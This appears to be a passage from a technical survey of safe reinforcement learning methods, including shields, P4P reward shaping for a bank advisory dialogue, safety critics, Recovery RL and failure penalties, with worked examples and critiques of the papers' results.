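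The test on single actions also fails to limit the total risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give an example where the limit is 20 per cent and the safest course has a risk of 10 per cent. The agent makes two choices. Taking the riskier option once raises the total to 19 per cent. Taking it both times raises the total to 27.1 per cent, which is over the limit, but the shield with δ = 0.5 allows it.

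Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can guarantee a probabilistic limit and also allow every policy that respects it. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit on the probability of death is 50 per cent. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms is acceptable, whichever room that is. But the shield observes only the room the agent is in, so if it allows both of these policies, it also allows one that takes the fatal action in both rooms and always dies. This conflict disappears when the limit is zero. For other limits, they construct shields that start by allowing only the safest actions, then permit further choices one at a time if the total risk stays within the limit.

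### Planning a useful recovery

Solving a game or computing probabilities for every state is impractical when a machine moves through a continuous space. *Model predictive shielding* uses simulation instead. The designer supplies a backup policy, such as full braking. Before each action, a program simulates that action followed by the backup policy. If the simulated machine reaches a safe resting state, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the backup policy takes over. For the cart, this checks the braking margin without a formula.

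A backup policy that only brakes may leave a robot standing in front of an obstacle it could have driven round. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let a planner choose the recovery instead. It looks for the actions that maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

on condition that the backup policy could still bring the robot to safety from every state along the way. Q is the agent's own estimate of future return, so the plan takes account of rewards beyond its n steps. The robot carries out the first action and checks again. If the planner finds nothing, the backup policy takes over as before. The agent learns from the planned actions and receives a large penalty whenever its own proposal triggers the shield.

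Banerjee and colleagues compared both versions on 13 simulated tasks, with n = 5. In the five tasks with a fixed environment, neither version needed its shield. In the other eight, which had moving obstacles such as rotating walls with a narrow gap, the shield intervened on average 21.3 times per episode with planning and 90.4 times without, a reduction of 76 per cent. These averages come from the results for each task; the paper's text gives 24.7 and 124.1. Over all 13 tasks, the average return was about 40 per cent higher with planning. The paper reports 29 per cent, which is how much lower the return was without planning.

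Three algorithms that used penalties or cost limits instead of a shield had negative returns in all eight moving tasks. Banerjee and colleagues explain that these agents learned to avoid the goal along with the obstacles. The shield's advantage depends on a perfect model of an environment without randomness. Planning also took about 0.4 seconds per step when the shield intervened, ten times the interval between plans on Wang and colleagues' robot arm, though the code was unoptimised and could be made faster.

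### Rules that act only through reward

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) uses temporal-logic rules without a shield. A *restraining bolt* follows the automaton for a rule and gives the agent extra reward for behaviour that satisfies the rule. The agent sees the automaton's state and otherwise learns as usual. This requires no model of the environment's possible transitions.

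But a restraining bolt doesn't block any actions, so it can't guarantee that the agent will obey the rule in any particular trial. The agent may have to break the rule to learn that doing so earns less reward. Even after training, it obeys only if the extra reward is large enough and it has learned well. For example, the delivery robot that earned 1 more by cutting through a forbidden area would need a bonus of more than 1 for staying out.

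### Whether shields hinder learning

An agent that is forbidden to try an action cannot discover that the action is harmless or useful. Banerjee and colleagues' agents had this problem in a task with two thick rotating walls. Without planned recovery, the backup policy pushed the agent back whenever it approached the first gap, and most agents still could not get through at the end of training. Planning raised the average return from −0.9 to 13.0. The shielded baseline also failed in the bank-dialogue experiment for Planning for Potential.

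Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite in two small grid worlds, with five training runs per setting. In one, the agent had to cross slippery tiles near lava. Shielded agents earned high rewards early with few violations, while unshielded agents reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. In the other, an adversary patrolled the grid. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture and its reward stayed low. The shield helped because the agent did not have to learn avoidance by trial and error.

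Their software generated the safety model from the environment, so the model was exact. Pranger and Könighofer say that building such a model can take a lot of effort and requires expertise in modelling languages that many practitioners lack. They give this as one reason shields are little used. Their method is still limited to small state spaces.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies shielding with an incomplete model. The program starts with the possible transitions but has to estimate their probabilities from the agent's experience. It computes a range for each probability and updates the shield every 1,000 episodes. A *robust* shield uses the worst value in each range, and an *optimistic* shield uses the best. If the risk of an action lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per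 cent, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic shield allows it. The robust shield can therefore block an action the agent has hardly tried, just as it blocks one known to be dangerous.

In one task, the agent collected rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well and had to avoid crashing into it. The table gives averages over 100 training runs.

| Agent | Final reward | Unsafe episodes with the final policy |
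|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Shield with exact probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Robust shield with estimated probabilities | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The shield with exact probabilities lowered the reward by about 10.5 points, which is roughly the reduction that comes from obeying the limit. Using estimated probabilities lowered it by another 11.6 points and made the policy hardly any safer. In most of the five tasks, violations during training were about as frequent with estimated probabilities as with exact ones.

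Too much caution can make the final policy less safe. In an aircraft task, the agent soon found an imperfect route, and repeated flights along it narrowed the estimated range of its risk. The robust shield then kept the agent on this route, although an untried route might have been safer.

The result also depends on how far ahead the shield looks. In a task with two roads, each 100 steps long, shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead let the agent take the higher-reward but riskier road, and 40.1 per cent of episodes were unsafe. With a shield that looked 100 steps ahead, no episodes were unsafe, but the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

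To keep the agent exploring, Brorholt and colleagues let it ignore the shield whenever it took a random action, which it did in 5 per cent of steps. When they confined random actions to those the shield allowed, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had found an acceptable route. As a result, it missed better routes in two tasks. Their method therefore allows some dangerous actions during training to get a better shield later.

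*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a case where even the list of possible transitions is unknown. It assumes that every possible transition has some minimum probability. If this minimum is 1 per cent, the chance of missing a given transition in 1,000 tries is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. But this requires the agent to take the action 1,000 times, which the experiments assume it can do in a simulator.

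## Planning for Potential: a shield combined with planned progress, 2022

The bank's adviser could satisfy its shield by asking questions forever. *Planning for potential* (den Hengst, François-Lavet and colleagues, 2022) adds an incentive to move on. Its algorithm, P4P, derives both a shield and a potential from the safety game. The potential rises as the agent gets closer to a goal by a safe route.

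### What a rule costs

The best safe policy cannot earn more reward than the best policy overall, because the safe policies are a subset of all policies. Den Hengst and colleagues state this as their first theorem. They argue that earlier work on shields mostly studied cases where the two policies earn the same reward, because unsafe behaviour also loses reward. One example is the slippery grid of Pranger and Könighofer, where the agent received 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into the lava, so it had a reason to avoid the lava even without a shield.

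In finance and healthcare, rules often exist because the behaviour they forbid is rewarding. Medical guidelines, for instance, protect organs from damage during treatment to preserve the patient's later quality of life, which a reward for successful treatment may leave out.

The longer a rule delays the reward, the more it lowers the discounted return. Suppose the adviser receives a reward of 1 for its first recommendation and no other reward, with γ = 0.9. Without rules, it recommends in the first turn and its return is 1. If it must first ask for the objective, its return is at most 0.9. If it must also explain why the bank analyses customers' profiles and then disclose the profile, it can recommend no earlier than the fourth turn, for a return of at most 0.729.

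Rules of this kind hinder exploration more. In the bank experiment, an agent choosing at random from its 38 actions would have a 1 in 38 chance of picking a particular action, but only about a 1 in 2 million chance of picking a particular sequence of four. The real odds are better because other turns can come in between and several actions may serve the same purpose, but they still fall steeply with every step the rules add.

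### Counting the steps to a goal

The designer describes the goal with the same labels as the rules, for example "the adviser recommends". For each safe state g of the game, Δ(g) is the number of moves in the shortest safe sequence that ends with a move meeting the goal. If the agent can meet the goal immediately, Δ is 1. The potential is the progress since the start, multiplied by a constant c:

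Φ(g) = c(Δ(start) − Δ(g)).

Before training, a program builds and solves the safety game and computes Φ for every safe state. During training, the agent chooses only among actions the shield allows. After each step, the program updates the state of the game and adds γΦ(g′) − Φ(g) to the reward. The agent can otherwise use any standard learning algorithm.

In the adviser's game, the shortest safe sequence is to ask and then recommend, so Δ is 2 at the start and 1 once the objective is known. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, a question that reveals the objective earns 0.9, and one that the customer ignores earns nothing. Each question after the objective is known loses 0.1, so the adviser now has a reason to stop asking, although it can still ask forever.

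Den Hengst and colleagues use the example of a car in a gated parking lot. At each step, the car either drives or pushes a button that opens the gate. The rule forbids driving until the gate is open, and the goal is to be outside.

| Situation | Δ | Φ with c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate closed, car inside | 3 | 0 |
| Gate open, car inside | 2 | 1 |
| Car outside | 1 | 2 |

The distance outside is 1 rather than 0 because the goal counts as reached only when the car takes an action there. With γ = 0.9, pushing the button earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and driving out earns 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. Pushing the button again when the gate is already open earns 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. The potential does not need to discourage driving into the closed gate, because the shield blocks that action.

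The game contains only what matters for the rules, so it is usually much smaller than the full environment. Any shortest-path algorithm can find the distances, either in advance or when the agent first visits a state.

The procedure in *Learning to Behave* (den Hengst, 2023), a doctoral thesis that reprints the article, does not quite match the definition of Δ. It tests whether any combination of labels would meet the goal without first checking that the combination is possible and safe in the current state. Implemented as written, it makes every distance 1 and every potential 0. It can also recurse forever when an action leaves the game state unchanged. A breadth-first search backwards from the goal along permitted moves would avoid both errors.

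### Choosing the constant c

For c, any positive number satisfies the theory, but its size can affect how fast a neural network learns. If the designer knows roughly the highest reward available, one option is to divide it by the distance from the start:

c = R_max/Δ(start).

For a reward of 1 in the parking lot, this gives c = 1/3.

The alternative is to estimate c during training from the rewards the agent collects between changes of the game state. Den Hengst and colleagues illustrate this with an episode of five steps, in which the first four rewards are −1 and the last is 20. The game changes state after the third and fifth steps, so the totals are −3 and 19. The program stores these totals, averages them and reverses the sign of the average.

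If only the −3 counts as a cost, c is 3. Averaging both totals gives 8, so c = −8, which would reward the agent for moving away from the goal. For tasks where most rewards are zero, den Hengst and colleagues suggest shifting all rewards so that none is positive. Their five-step example needs the same shift, unless the program leaves out the final reward. The potential also changes during training because c is estimated. If the program computes each bonus with the latest c, early bonuses do not cancel exactly.

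### A grid where the forbidden cells cost nothing

The first experiment used a grid from Alshiekh and colleagues. The agent had to visit four areas in order and received a reward of 1 after visiting them all. The rules forbade entering the grey cells, but the agent lost no reward for doing so. The agents used Q-learning with a separate value for each pair of state and action, a learning rate of 0.2 and γ = 0.95. Each version trained for 10,000 episodes with each of ten random seeds, and the share of random actions fell from 20 to 1 per cent during training.

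P4P needed fewer training episodes to learn to complete the task in few steps than either the shielded agent without a potential or the unshielded agent. Both other agents eventually found the best behaviour too, so the potential sped up learning without improving the final result. Den Hengst and colleagues recorded violations but report only episode lengths for this experiment, so their results don't show how many unsafe trials the shield prevented.

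The value of c hardly mattered. *Planning for Potential* estimated the average cost of a step at 0.008 and tried c = 0.00001, c = 2, and a c tuned during training. Agents with either fixed value learned slightly faster than those that had to estimate it. If the Q-values start at zero, they come entirely from the bonuses until the agent first completes the task. Changing c then scales them all equally, so their ranking and the agent's choices stay the same. This would explain why two values differing by a factor of 200,000 performed alike.

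On long routes, discounting can make the bonus for progress negative. An agent that has already made k steps of progress receives a bonus of c(γ − (1 − γ)k) for the next one. With γ = 0.95, this is zero at k = 19 and negative after that. An average cost of 0.008 suggests a safe route of about 125 moves, in which case most steps towards the goal had a negative bonus. Standing still earns γc less than a step forward, so progress is still the better choice under the potential, but the agent has to try the worse actions before it can learn this.

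### A bank's rules in conversation

The second experiment came from banking. ING Bank funded the work and employed den Hengst. The researchers extracted every statement about conversations between a bank and its customers from a regulatory document, and turned these into formulas with the help of two experts. They used the operator W, or "weak until", where p W q means that p holds until q does, or forever if q never does. With W, the earlier rule about the customer's objective, which needed two cases, becomes ¬recommend W objective known.

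| Rule in the document | What the formula demands |
|---|---|
| Explain the expected result and check that the customer understands it | After a recommendation, only explain or recommend until the customer understands |
| No recommendation on an unverified profile | After disclosing the profile, do not recommend until the customer verifies it |
| No deviation from the risk profile without consent | Do not recommend a deviating product until the customer confirms |
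| Objective first | Do not recommend until the objective is known |
| Profile first | Do not recommend until the adviser has disclosed the profile |
| Need for analysis first | Do not recommend until the adviser has explained the need |

The formula for the first rule is weaker than the sentence it represents. An adviser satisfies it if it keeps recommending products and never explains anything, or if the conversation ends right after the recommendation. The shield enforces the formula, so zero violations do not prove that every customer received an explanation.

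The adviser talked to a simulated customer. It lost 1 point per turn and gained 20 at the end if it had provided the information the customer needed. Each state consisted of 136 yes-or-no features describing the customer's likely preferences and the course of the conversation. That allows 2¹³⁶ states, far too many for a table, so the agents used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q-values. Each version trained on 30,000 dialogues with five random seeds, with 500 test dialogues after every 1,000 training dialogues. The goal for P4P was a recommendation.

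The table gives the averages on the test dialogues, as den Hengst reprints them. Accuracy is the share of dialogues in which the customer received the right information.

| Agent | Dialogues with a violation | Accuracy | Turns | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no potential | 80.16% | 65.84% | 7.73 | 5.43 |
| Potential only | 74.00% | 79.60% | 9.49 | 6.43 |
| Shield only | 0% | 0% | 11.93 | −11.93 |
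| Shield and potential (P4P) | 0% | 79.16% | 10.01 | 5.82 |

The safety comes from the shield. Without a shield, the potential lowered violations by only 6 percentage points, less than the uncertainty in either figure, and the agent still broke a rule in nearly three out of four dialogues. If the plain agent broke rules as often throughout training as in the final tests, about 24,000 of its 30,000 training dialogues were unsafe. A shield with a correct abstraction reduces this number to zero, with or without the potential.

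The potential helped the agents learn. With the shield alone, no agent learned to give the right information in 30,000 dialogues, while agents with both components did so in 79 per cent of the tests. When the shield works, the potential therefore reduces the number of *safe* trials needed to reach a given performance. Its advantage grew as den Hengst and colleagues added rules. Here c did affect the speed of learning, with agents learning faster at c = 8 than at c = 1, but the final results did not differ significantly.

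The potential also raised accuracy by 14 points without a shield, when the agent was free to ignore the rules. These agents took almost two more turns per dialogue. Accuracy may have improved because the steps the rules require, such as finding out the customer's objective, also help the adviser choose the right information.

Den Hengst and colleagues conclude that combining learning with reasoning can make an agent safe with negligible loss of performance. Among agents with the potential, adding the shield lowered the reward from 6.43 to 5.82. Each figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval of nearly 2 points either way, so the data would also fit a true drop of 3 points. P4P earned more than the plain unshielded agent. This does not contradict the theorem about safe policies, which compares the best possible policies, not those an agent has found after 30,000 dialogues.

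The shielded baseline's failure is also specific to this set-up, in which all agents used the same learning algorithm and at most 30 per cent of their actions were random. The experiment did not include a shielded agent with a simpler bonus, such as a few points for any permitted recommendation, so it does not show whether distances in the safety game help more than a cruder hint about the goal.

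### Where the distance misleads

Two further theorems connect the potential to the Q-values of the best safe policy, for tasks whose only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. Under the first, an action that reaches the goal at once is better than any that does not. Under the second, Theorem 3, an action leading to a shorter distance is better than one leading to a longer distance, unless the agent was already within one step of the goal when it took the latter.

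The proof of Theorem 3 assumes that the rules and the goal refer only to the agent's own actions. For example, an adviser that must explain the need for analysis and then make a recommendation can do so in two turns, whatever the customer says. The distance in the game then equals the true number of steps, and a shorter distance means less discounting. But the gate, the cells of the grid and the customer's consent are part of the environment, so the theorem covers neither the parking example nor the two experiments. It does cover a bank limited to the last two rules in the table. Den Hengst and colleagues present such cases as inspiration for the algorithm, not as a guarantee.

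When the result of an action depends on the environment, the shortest route may depend on luck. Suppose a customer has a one in ten chance of answering each time the adviser asks for the objective. The adviser can instead look it up in the bank's files, which takes two turns and always works. Asking until the customer answers and then recommending takes two turns at best but 11 on average, while looking up the objective and then recommending always takes three. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1, the look-up is worth 0.81 and repeated asking 0.47.

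Yet Δ(start) is 2, because the customer cooperates in the shortest sequence. Δ is still 2 after the first turn of the look-up, so that turn earns no bonus. Asking earns an average bonus of 0.09c, so the potential favours the worse route. Den Hengst and colleagues concede that the distance can be too optimistic, but expect the effect to be limited because the agent will rarely see the improbable sequence. Rare bonuses can still favour the wrong action early in training, although the look-up remains the best policy under shaping.

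The same problem affects the paper's method for predicting whether rules will reduce reward, which compares the shortest route to the goal with and without the rules. A rule might close a reliable route and leave open an unreliable one of the same length. The method would then predict no loss, even though the best safe policy earns less reward.

### Endings, dead ends and missing memory

Den Hengst and colleagues say that shaping preserves the best policy even if the designer chooses the wrong goal. That requires the potential to be zero at the end of an episode, as Grześ showed. The algorithm as printed adds the usual shaping bonus on every step, including the last. In the parking lot with γ = 0.9 and c = 1, the car earns 0.9 for the button, 0.8 for driving out and −0.2 for its final action outside. After discounting, these bonuses add up to 1.458 instead of 0. Every successful episode ends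 with the same potential, so this surplus only strengthens the incentive to leave early, which the original reward also provides.

A nonzero final potential could do more harm in the bank. If the customer volunteers an objective, the adviser can explain the need for analysis, disclose the profile and, once the customer has verified it, recommend in the third turn, so suppose the start has a distance of 3. The potential after a recommendation is then 2c, or 16 with c = 8. Ignoring discounting, a dialogue that ends after an unsuitable recommendation keeps 16 points in bonuses, nearly as much as the 20 for the right information, while one that ends without any progress keeps none. Good advice still earns 20 points more than bad advice, but an adviser that can't work out what the customer needs would learn to recommend something anyway. Setting the final potential to zero would remove this incentive.

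Some safe states have no route to the goal. On a poster with the same title as the article, den Hengst, François-Lavet and colleagues give such states an infinite distance and a progress of −∞. The bonuses cannot cancel if a potential is infinite. If the goal is badly chosen, the best policy may lead through one of these states, and an infinite penalty would rule that policy out. A large finite distance would be enough to discourage the agent from entering them. The article computes potentials only for safe states and does not specify what potential the unshielded agents had after they broke a rule.

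The agent also needs the state of the game as input, because the bonus depends on it. But the printed algorithm updates the policy using only the state of the environment. If an agent could see only the customer's last message, a question after the same message might earn 0.9c in one conversation and lose 0.1c in another, depending on whether the customer had stated an objective earlier. With a final potential of zero, shaping would still preserve the ranking of policies, but Q-learning might not find the best one, because it relies on the state containing everything relevant to future rewards.

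Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) solve this problem in *RECREG*, a method for enforcing rules that an automaton can track. They give the agent the automaton's state as well as the environment's, and note that a policy without this memory may be unable to meet a safety limit or may earn less reward than it could. The adviser's 136 features included the dialogue history, so its network may have had most of what it needed. In the grid, all the agents learned to visit the areas in order, so their state must have contained some record of earlier visits.

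Because P4P uses a shield, it also needs a correct abstraction. Den Hengst and colleagues point out that a program can detect some errors in the abstraction during operation, when the environment does something the abstraction excludes. The program can then hand control to a person or a backup policy. For example, if a customer gets past the bank's order form by typing a space, a human adviser could step in before the next page shows a product. Handing over control would not prevent a breach if the unexpected event was itself the breach.

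### Shields and shaping after 2022

No other group appears to have published a replication of the bank experiment by October 2026. Several groups have combined shields with progress rewards or planning in other ways. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), which appeared a month after P4P, studies agents that cannot see the full state of the environment. In one set of experiments, the agents trained with extra reward, in most tasks based on their distance to a target, and were then tested on the original rewards so that their final scores were comparable. However, extra reward that depends directly on distance lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping.

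In *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Qian and Mitsch consider machines that move continuously. They take the extra reward from a formal model that combines motion with discrete events, such as switching a brake on. They criticise shielding and related methods for treating verification and training largely as separate tasks. In *Shielded Planning Guided Data-Efficient and Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Qin and Kan (2024) add path planning and a shield to policy optimisation. They aim to keep robots safe during training and help them explore more efficiently.

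One question on the P4P poster was whether an agent could learn the model of its environment instead of receiving it from a designer. RECREG addresses this by training a task policy to pursue the reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever breaking a rule. The shield accepts an action of the task policy only if the probability of breaking a rule stays below a threshold when the backup policy takes over afterwards. A designer who allows a 5 per cent risk over an episode of 100 steps can set the threshold at 0.05 per cent per step, so that the risks of the individual steps don't add up to more than 5 per cent.

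RECREG's guarantee holds from the start of training if the exact transition probabilities are known, whereas P4P needs only a list of possible transitions. RECREG can also estimate the probabilities from data, which gives a statistical guarantee, or learn the danger of each action directly. For the direct method, Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the estimates converge, but the agent can break rules while its estimates are still wrong.

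Goodall and Belardinelli also suggest that RECREG could learn faster with reward shaping, which researchers already use with reward machines. Reward machines are automata that determine an agent's reward.

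## Learned danger estimates and short look-ahead, from 2020

The methods described so far all need knowledge in advance. Potential fields need a map, Lyapunov functions need equations of motion, and shields need rules and a list of possible transitions. Sometimes a designer has none of these and can only tell when the agent has failed. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) assumes only that failures can be detected. The agent receives a 1 when it fails and a 0 otherwise, and has to learn from its failures which actions lead to them.

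### Estimating the chance of failure

A *safety critic* is a learned estimate of the chance or cost of future failure after an action. It works like an ordinary Q-function, with failures in place of rewards. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, define it by

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′, a′)],

where c is 1 if s is a failure state and 0 otherwise. E stands for the average over the next state s′ and over the action a′ that the agent's policy would choose there. The discount γ is separate from the one for rewards. With γ = 1, Q is the probability that the agent will eventually fail. After each real step, the program moves a neural network's estimate for that state and action towards the right-hand side.

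Suppose the policy of the cart that rolls towards a wall is to brake once it reaches speed 4 and to keep braking as it slows down. At distance 5 and speed 4, the crash is three steps away, so the estimate should be γ³. Accelerating from distance 9 and speed 3 leads to this state, so the estimate for accelerating there should be γ⁴. If the program stores and replays every step, one crash is enough to raise all these estimates. The cart's Q-learning agent needed several crashes because its update used the best action in each state, even if it had not tried that action, whereas the critic's update uses the actions the policy would choose.

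This also means the critic measures how dangerous an action is under the agent's current policy, whereas the braking margin measures the best the cart could do. At distance 9 and speed 3, holding the speed is safe if the cart brakes afterwards. If the current policy would accelerate next, the cart will crash, and the critic should rate holding as dangerous too.

The program intervenes when the estimate exceeds a threshold. With γ = 0.6, an inevitable crash has the value 0.6 one step ahead, 0.36 two steps ahead and 0.216 three steps ahead. With a threshold of 0.3, the program would therefore intervene only at distance 2 and speed 3, when braking can no longer help. To block the fatal acceleration, the threshold would have to be below 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. A higher γ gives earlier warning, but when Thananjeyan and colleagues raised it too far in their navigation tasks, high estimates spread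 to so many states that safe and unsafe ones became hard to tell apart.

### Rejecting risky actions

A critic that has seen few failures may underestimate the danger of actions the agent has hardly tried. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore add a term to the update that raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. If every state and action had its own number in a table, the estimate would settle at

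target + α(π/μ − 1).

The target is the right-hand side of the ordinary update, π is how often the policy chooses the action in that state, μ is how often the action occurs there in the data, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the data from one state contains 90 per cent braking and 10 per cent accelerating, while the policy chooses each half the time. With α = 0.05, the estimate for accelerating rises by 0.05 × (5 − 1) = 0.2, and the estimate for braking falls by about 0.02. The critic overestimates the danger of the policy's actions on average, though it can underestimate the danger of an action that is common in the data.

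Before each step, the program draws an action from the policy and checks whether its estimated risk is at most

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − F).

Here χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and F is the share of episodes that failed in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and F = 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If F is larger than χ, the threshold is negative and no probability can meet it.

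In practice, the program draws 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimate among those that pass the threshold test, or the lowest overall if none passes. Either way, this is the lowest of the 100, so the threshold doesn't affect the choice. The limit χ still affects the policy updates, which have to keep the predicted failure probability below it.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit how much the policy can change in one update, and prove an upper bound on the failure probability of each new policy. The bound includes a term for this change, which is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 this factor is 10,000, so the bound can easily exceed 1 unless the critic overestimates the danger enough to offset that term.

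The experiments covered five simulated tasks. In two, a point or a car had to avoid traps in a maze. In two more, a robot arm had to push a block without letting it topple or leave an area. In the last, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The comparison included TRPO without any safety measure, TRPO with a penalty of 10 for failing, CPO, and a method that trains several critics to estimate uncertainty. The permitted failure rate was 3 per cent.

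The conservative critic reduced the failure rate by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier safe exploration methods, and its task reward was similar to or better than theirs. CPO and the method with several critics also came close to zero failures eventually, but much later, so the methods differ mainly in how many failures they cause during training.

Even with χ = 0, the agent failed quite a few times because the critic's early estimates were poor. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. A stricter limit reduced failures further but slowed the growth of the reward.

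### Handing over to a recovery policy

Rejection sampling can only pick from actions that the task policy proposes. If the policy brakes in 1 per cent of cases, a batch of 100 samples contains no braking action about 37 per cent of the time. Recovery RL trains the task policy only to increase reward, without regard to safety, and trains a second policy only to lower the critic's danger estimate. When the task policy proposes an action with an estimate above the threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead.

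The idea of learning to recover is slightly older. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) splits the backup policy into two parts, one that drives the robot towards a safe resting point and one that keeps it there, and notes that reinforcement learning could train the first part. Recovery RL needs only nearby states with a low estimated risk, rather than a resting point.

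Thananjeyan and colleagues built two versions of the recovery policy. One learns directly which action has the lowest estimated risk. The other learns a model of the machine and plans the sequence of actions with the lowest total risk.

If the cart's task policy proposes to accelerate but the recovery policy brakes instead, the program records the outcome as if accelerating had caused it. The task policy therefore learns what follows from its proposals, including any intervention. When Thananjeyan and colleagues left out this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task. Like a shield that replaces actions, the recovery policy must stay on after training.

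Recovery RL was tested on six simulated tasks. In four, the agent had to navigate around obstacles, in one case using only images. In the other two, a robot arm had to pull a red block out from among others without toppling any, and one version added a moving obstacle. Every method with a critic received the same recorded data to train it. Recovery RL traded off successes and violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method.

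Thananjeyan and colleagues also ran tests on a real surgical robot. Guided by a camera, the robot had to move its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. Recovery RL was three times as efficient on this task, with three runs per method.

These factors refer to the ratio (successes + 1) / (violations + 1). An agent with 40 successes and 1 violation scores 20.5, as does one with 409 successes and 19 violations, so the ratio does not show how many unsafe trials a method avoids. The separate counts show that Recovery RL was among the safest methods in every simulated task. Its success rate also matched or exceeded the next best in all of them except the one with the moving obstacle. In episodes without violations, it generally reached a higher reward sooner.

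The version that planned its recovery did clearly better than the direct version in both block tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates for errors in the critic. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had predicted the danger, but the recovery policy took over too late or chose bad actions. They suggest using the same warning to call a human supervisor.

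Neither group compared conservative critics with recovery policies directly. The closest baseline in the Recovery RL experiments was the method from *Learning to be Safe* (2020), which trains a critic first and then uses it to constrain policies for new tasks. The baseline rejected risky actions and penalised the policy for risk, but it lacked the pessimistic update that conservative critics use. Recovery RL had the better ratio of task successes to constraint violations.

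### How large a failure penalty has to be

A designer can also skip the critic and subtract a fixed amount from the reward when the agent fails. Thananjeyan and colleagues included this *failure penalty* as a baseline because it worked surprisingly well, although results in the block task depended heavily on the penalty's size. Unlike potential-based shaping, a failure penalty can change which policy is best, as it is intended to. Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite penalty is enough to make the best policy safe.

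Suppose an unsafe course can earn at most G more than a safe one before the penalty, and failure follows at most n steps after the first unsafe action. A penalty p then lowers the return of the unsafe course by at least γⁿp. The unsafe course is therefore never worthwhile if

p > G/γⁿ.

If G is 10 and γ is 0.9, the penalty must exceed 10/0.729, or about 13.7, when failure comes three steps later. It must exceed 28.7 when failure comes ten steps later, and about 1,940 when it comes fifty steps later. Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one doomed state leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one.

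Once the penalty is large enough, the policy that maximises penalised return never fails when started from a state in the safe set. It therefore never incurs the penalty, and its penalised return equals its ordinary return. The same is true of any other policy that avoids failure, so no such policy has a higher ordinary return. The policy is therefore also optimal for the constrained task, and increasing the penalty further does not change this.

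The theorem assumes bounded rewards, deterministic dynamics, and a single upper limit on the time to failure from every irrecoverable state. Many smooth continuous-time models violate the last assumption. For example, a pole leaning past the point where its motor can hold it may take arbitrarily long to fall if it starts close enough to that point. Massiani and colleagues consider such predictions unrealistic and suggest using models with a bounded time to failure instead.

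The designer's choice of reward can greatly affect the penalty. In one example with γ = 0.6, a satellite had to settle at a certain distance from a planet without crashing or drifting out of radio range.

| Reward | Penalty that made the best policy safe |
|---|---|
| 1 for resting at the target distance | any positive amount |
| 1 for being near the target distance at any speed | 111 |
| −1 for moving fast, and a cost for using the thruster | 136 |

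The second design also rewards satellites that pass the target too fast to recover. The third penalizes some satellites that are still safe, which makes a short course that is bound to fail relatively more rewarding.

A penalty cannot implement a limit that permits some risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the agent may take a dangerous action at most 10 per cent of the time. The best policy always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, all frequencies are equally good, including those that break the limit. The theorem also assumes exact values, and whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network approximates them is an open question.

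None of this makes learning safe, because the theorem describes only the best policy. An agent that knows nothing about the penalty can discover it only by failing. If the cart's Q-learning agent starts with all estimates at zero and receives no other reward, raising the crash penalty from 1 to 1,000 multiplies every estimate by 1,000. The ranking of the actions and the number of crashes stay the same.

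### Paying the penalty in a model

Thomas and colleagues use a learned model to simulate runs in which the agent incurs the penalty. The program recognises failures in these runs from the engineer's description.

They assume that some number H* exists such that failure follows within H* steps of entering any irrecoverable state. This excludes, for example, a slow leak that the agent can delay indefinitely but never stop. For the cart, an irrecoverable state at speed v leads to a crash within v − 1 steps. The agent must also count the step that brings the cart into that state, so the required look-ahead equals the speed after the action. To see the danger of accelerating to speed 4, it must look four steps ahead. If the track is icy and the cart loses speed only on every other step, it may have to look seven steps ahead.

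In their calculation, the agent receives −C at every step after a failure, forever. Let n be the number of steps from the unsafe action to the failure. The unsafe course earns at most the highest reward r_max for n steps and then −C at every step. A safe course earns at least the lowest reward r_min at every step. The safe course is always better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γⁿ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and n = 4, C must exceed 0.52. This is the same condition as in the theorem of Massiani and colleagues, because a penalty of 0.52 at every step has the same discounted total as a single penalty of 5.2.

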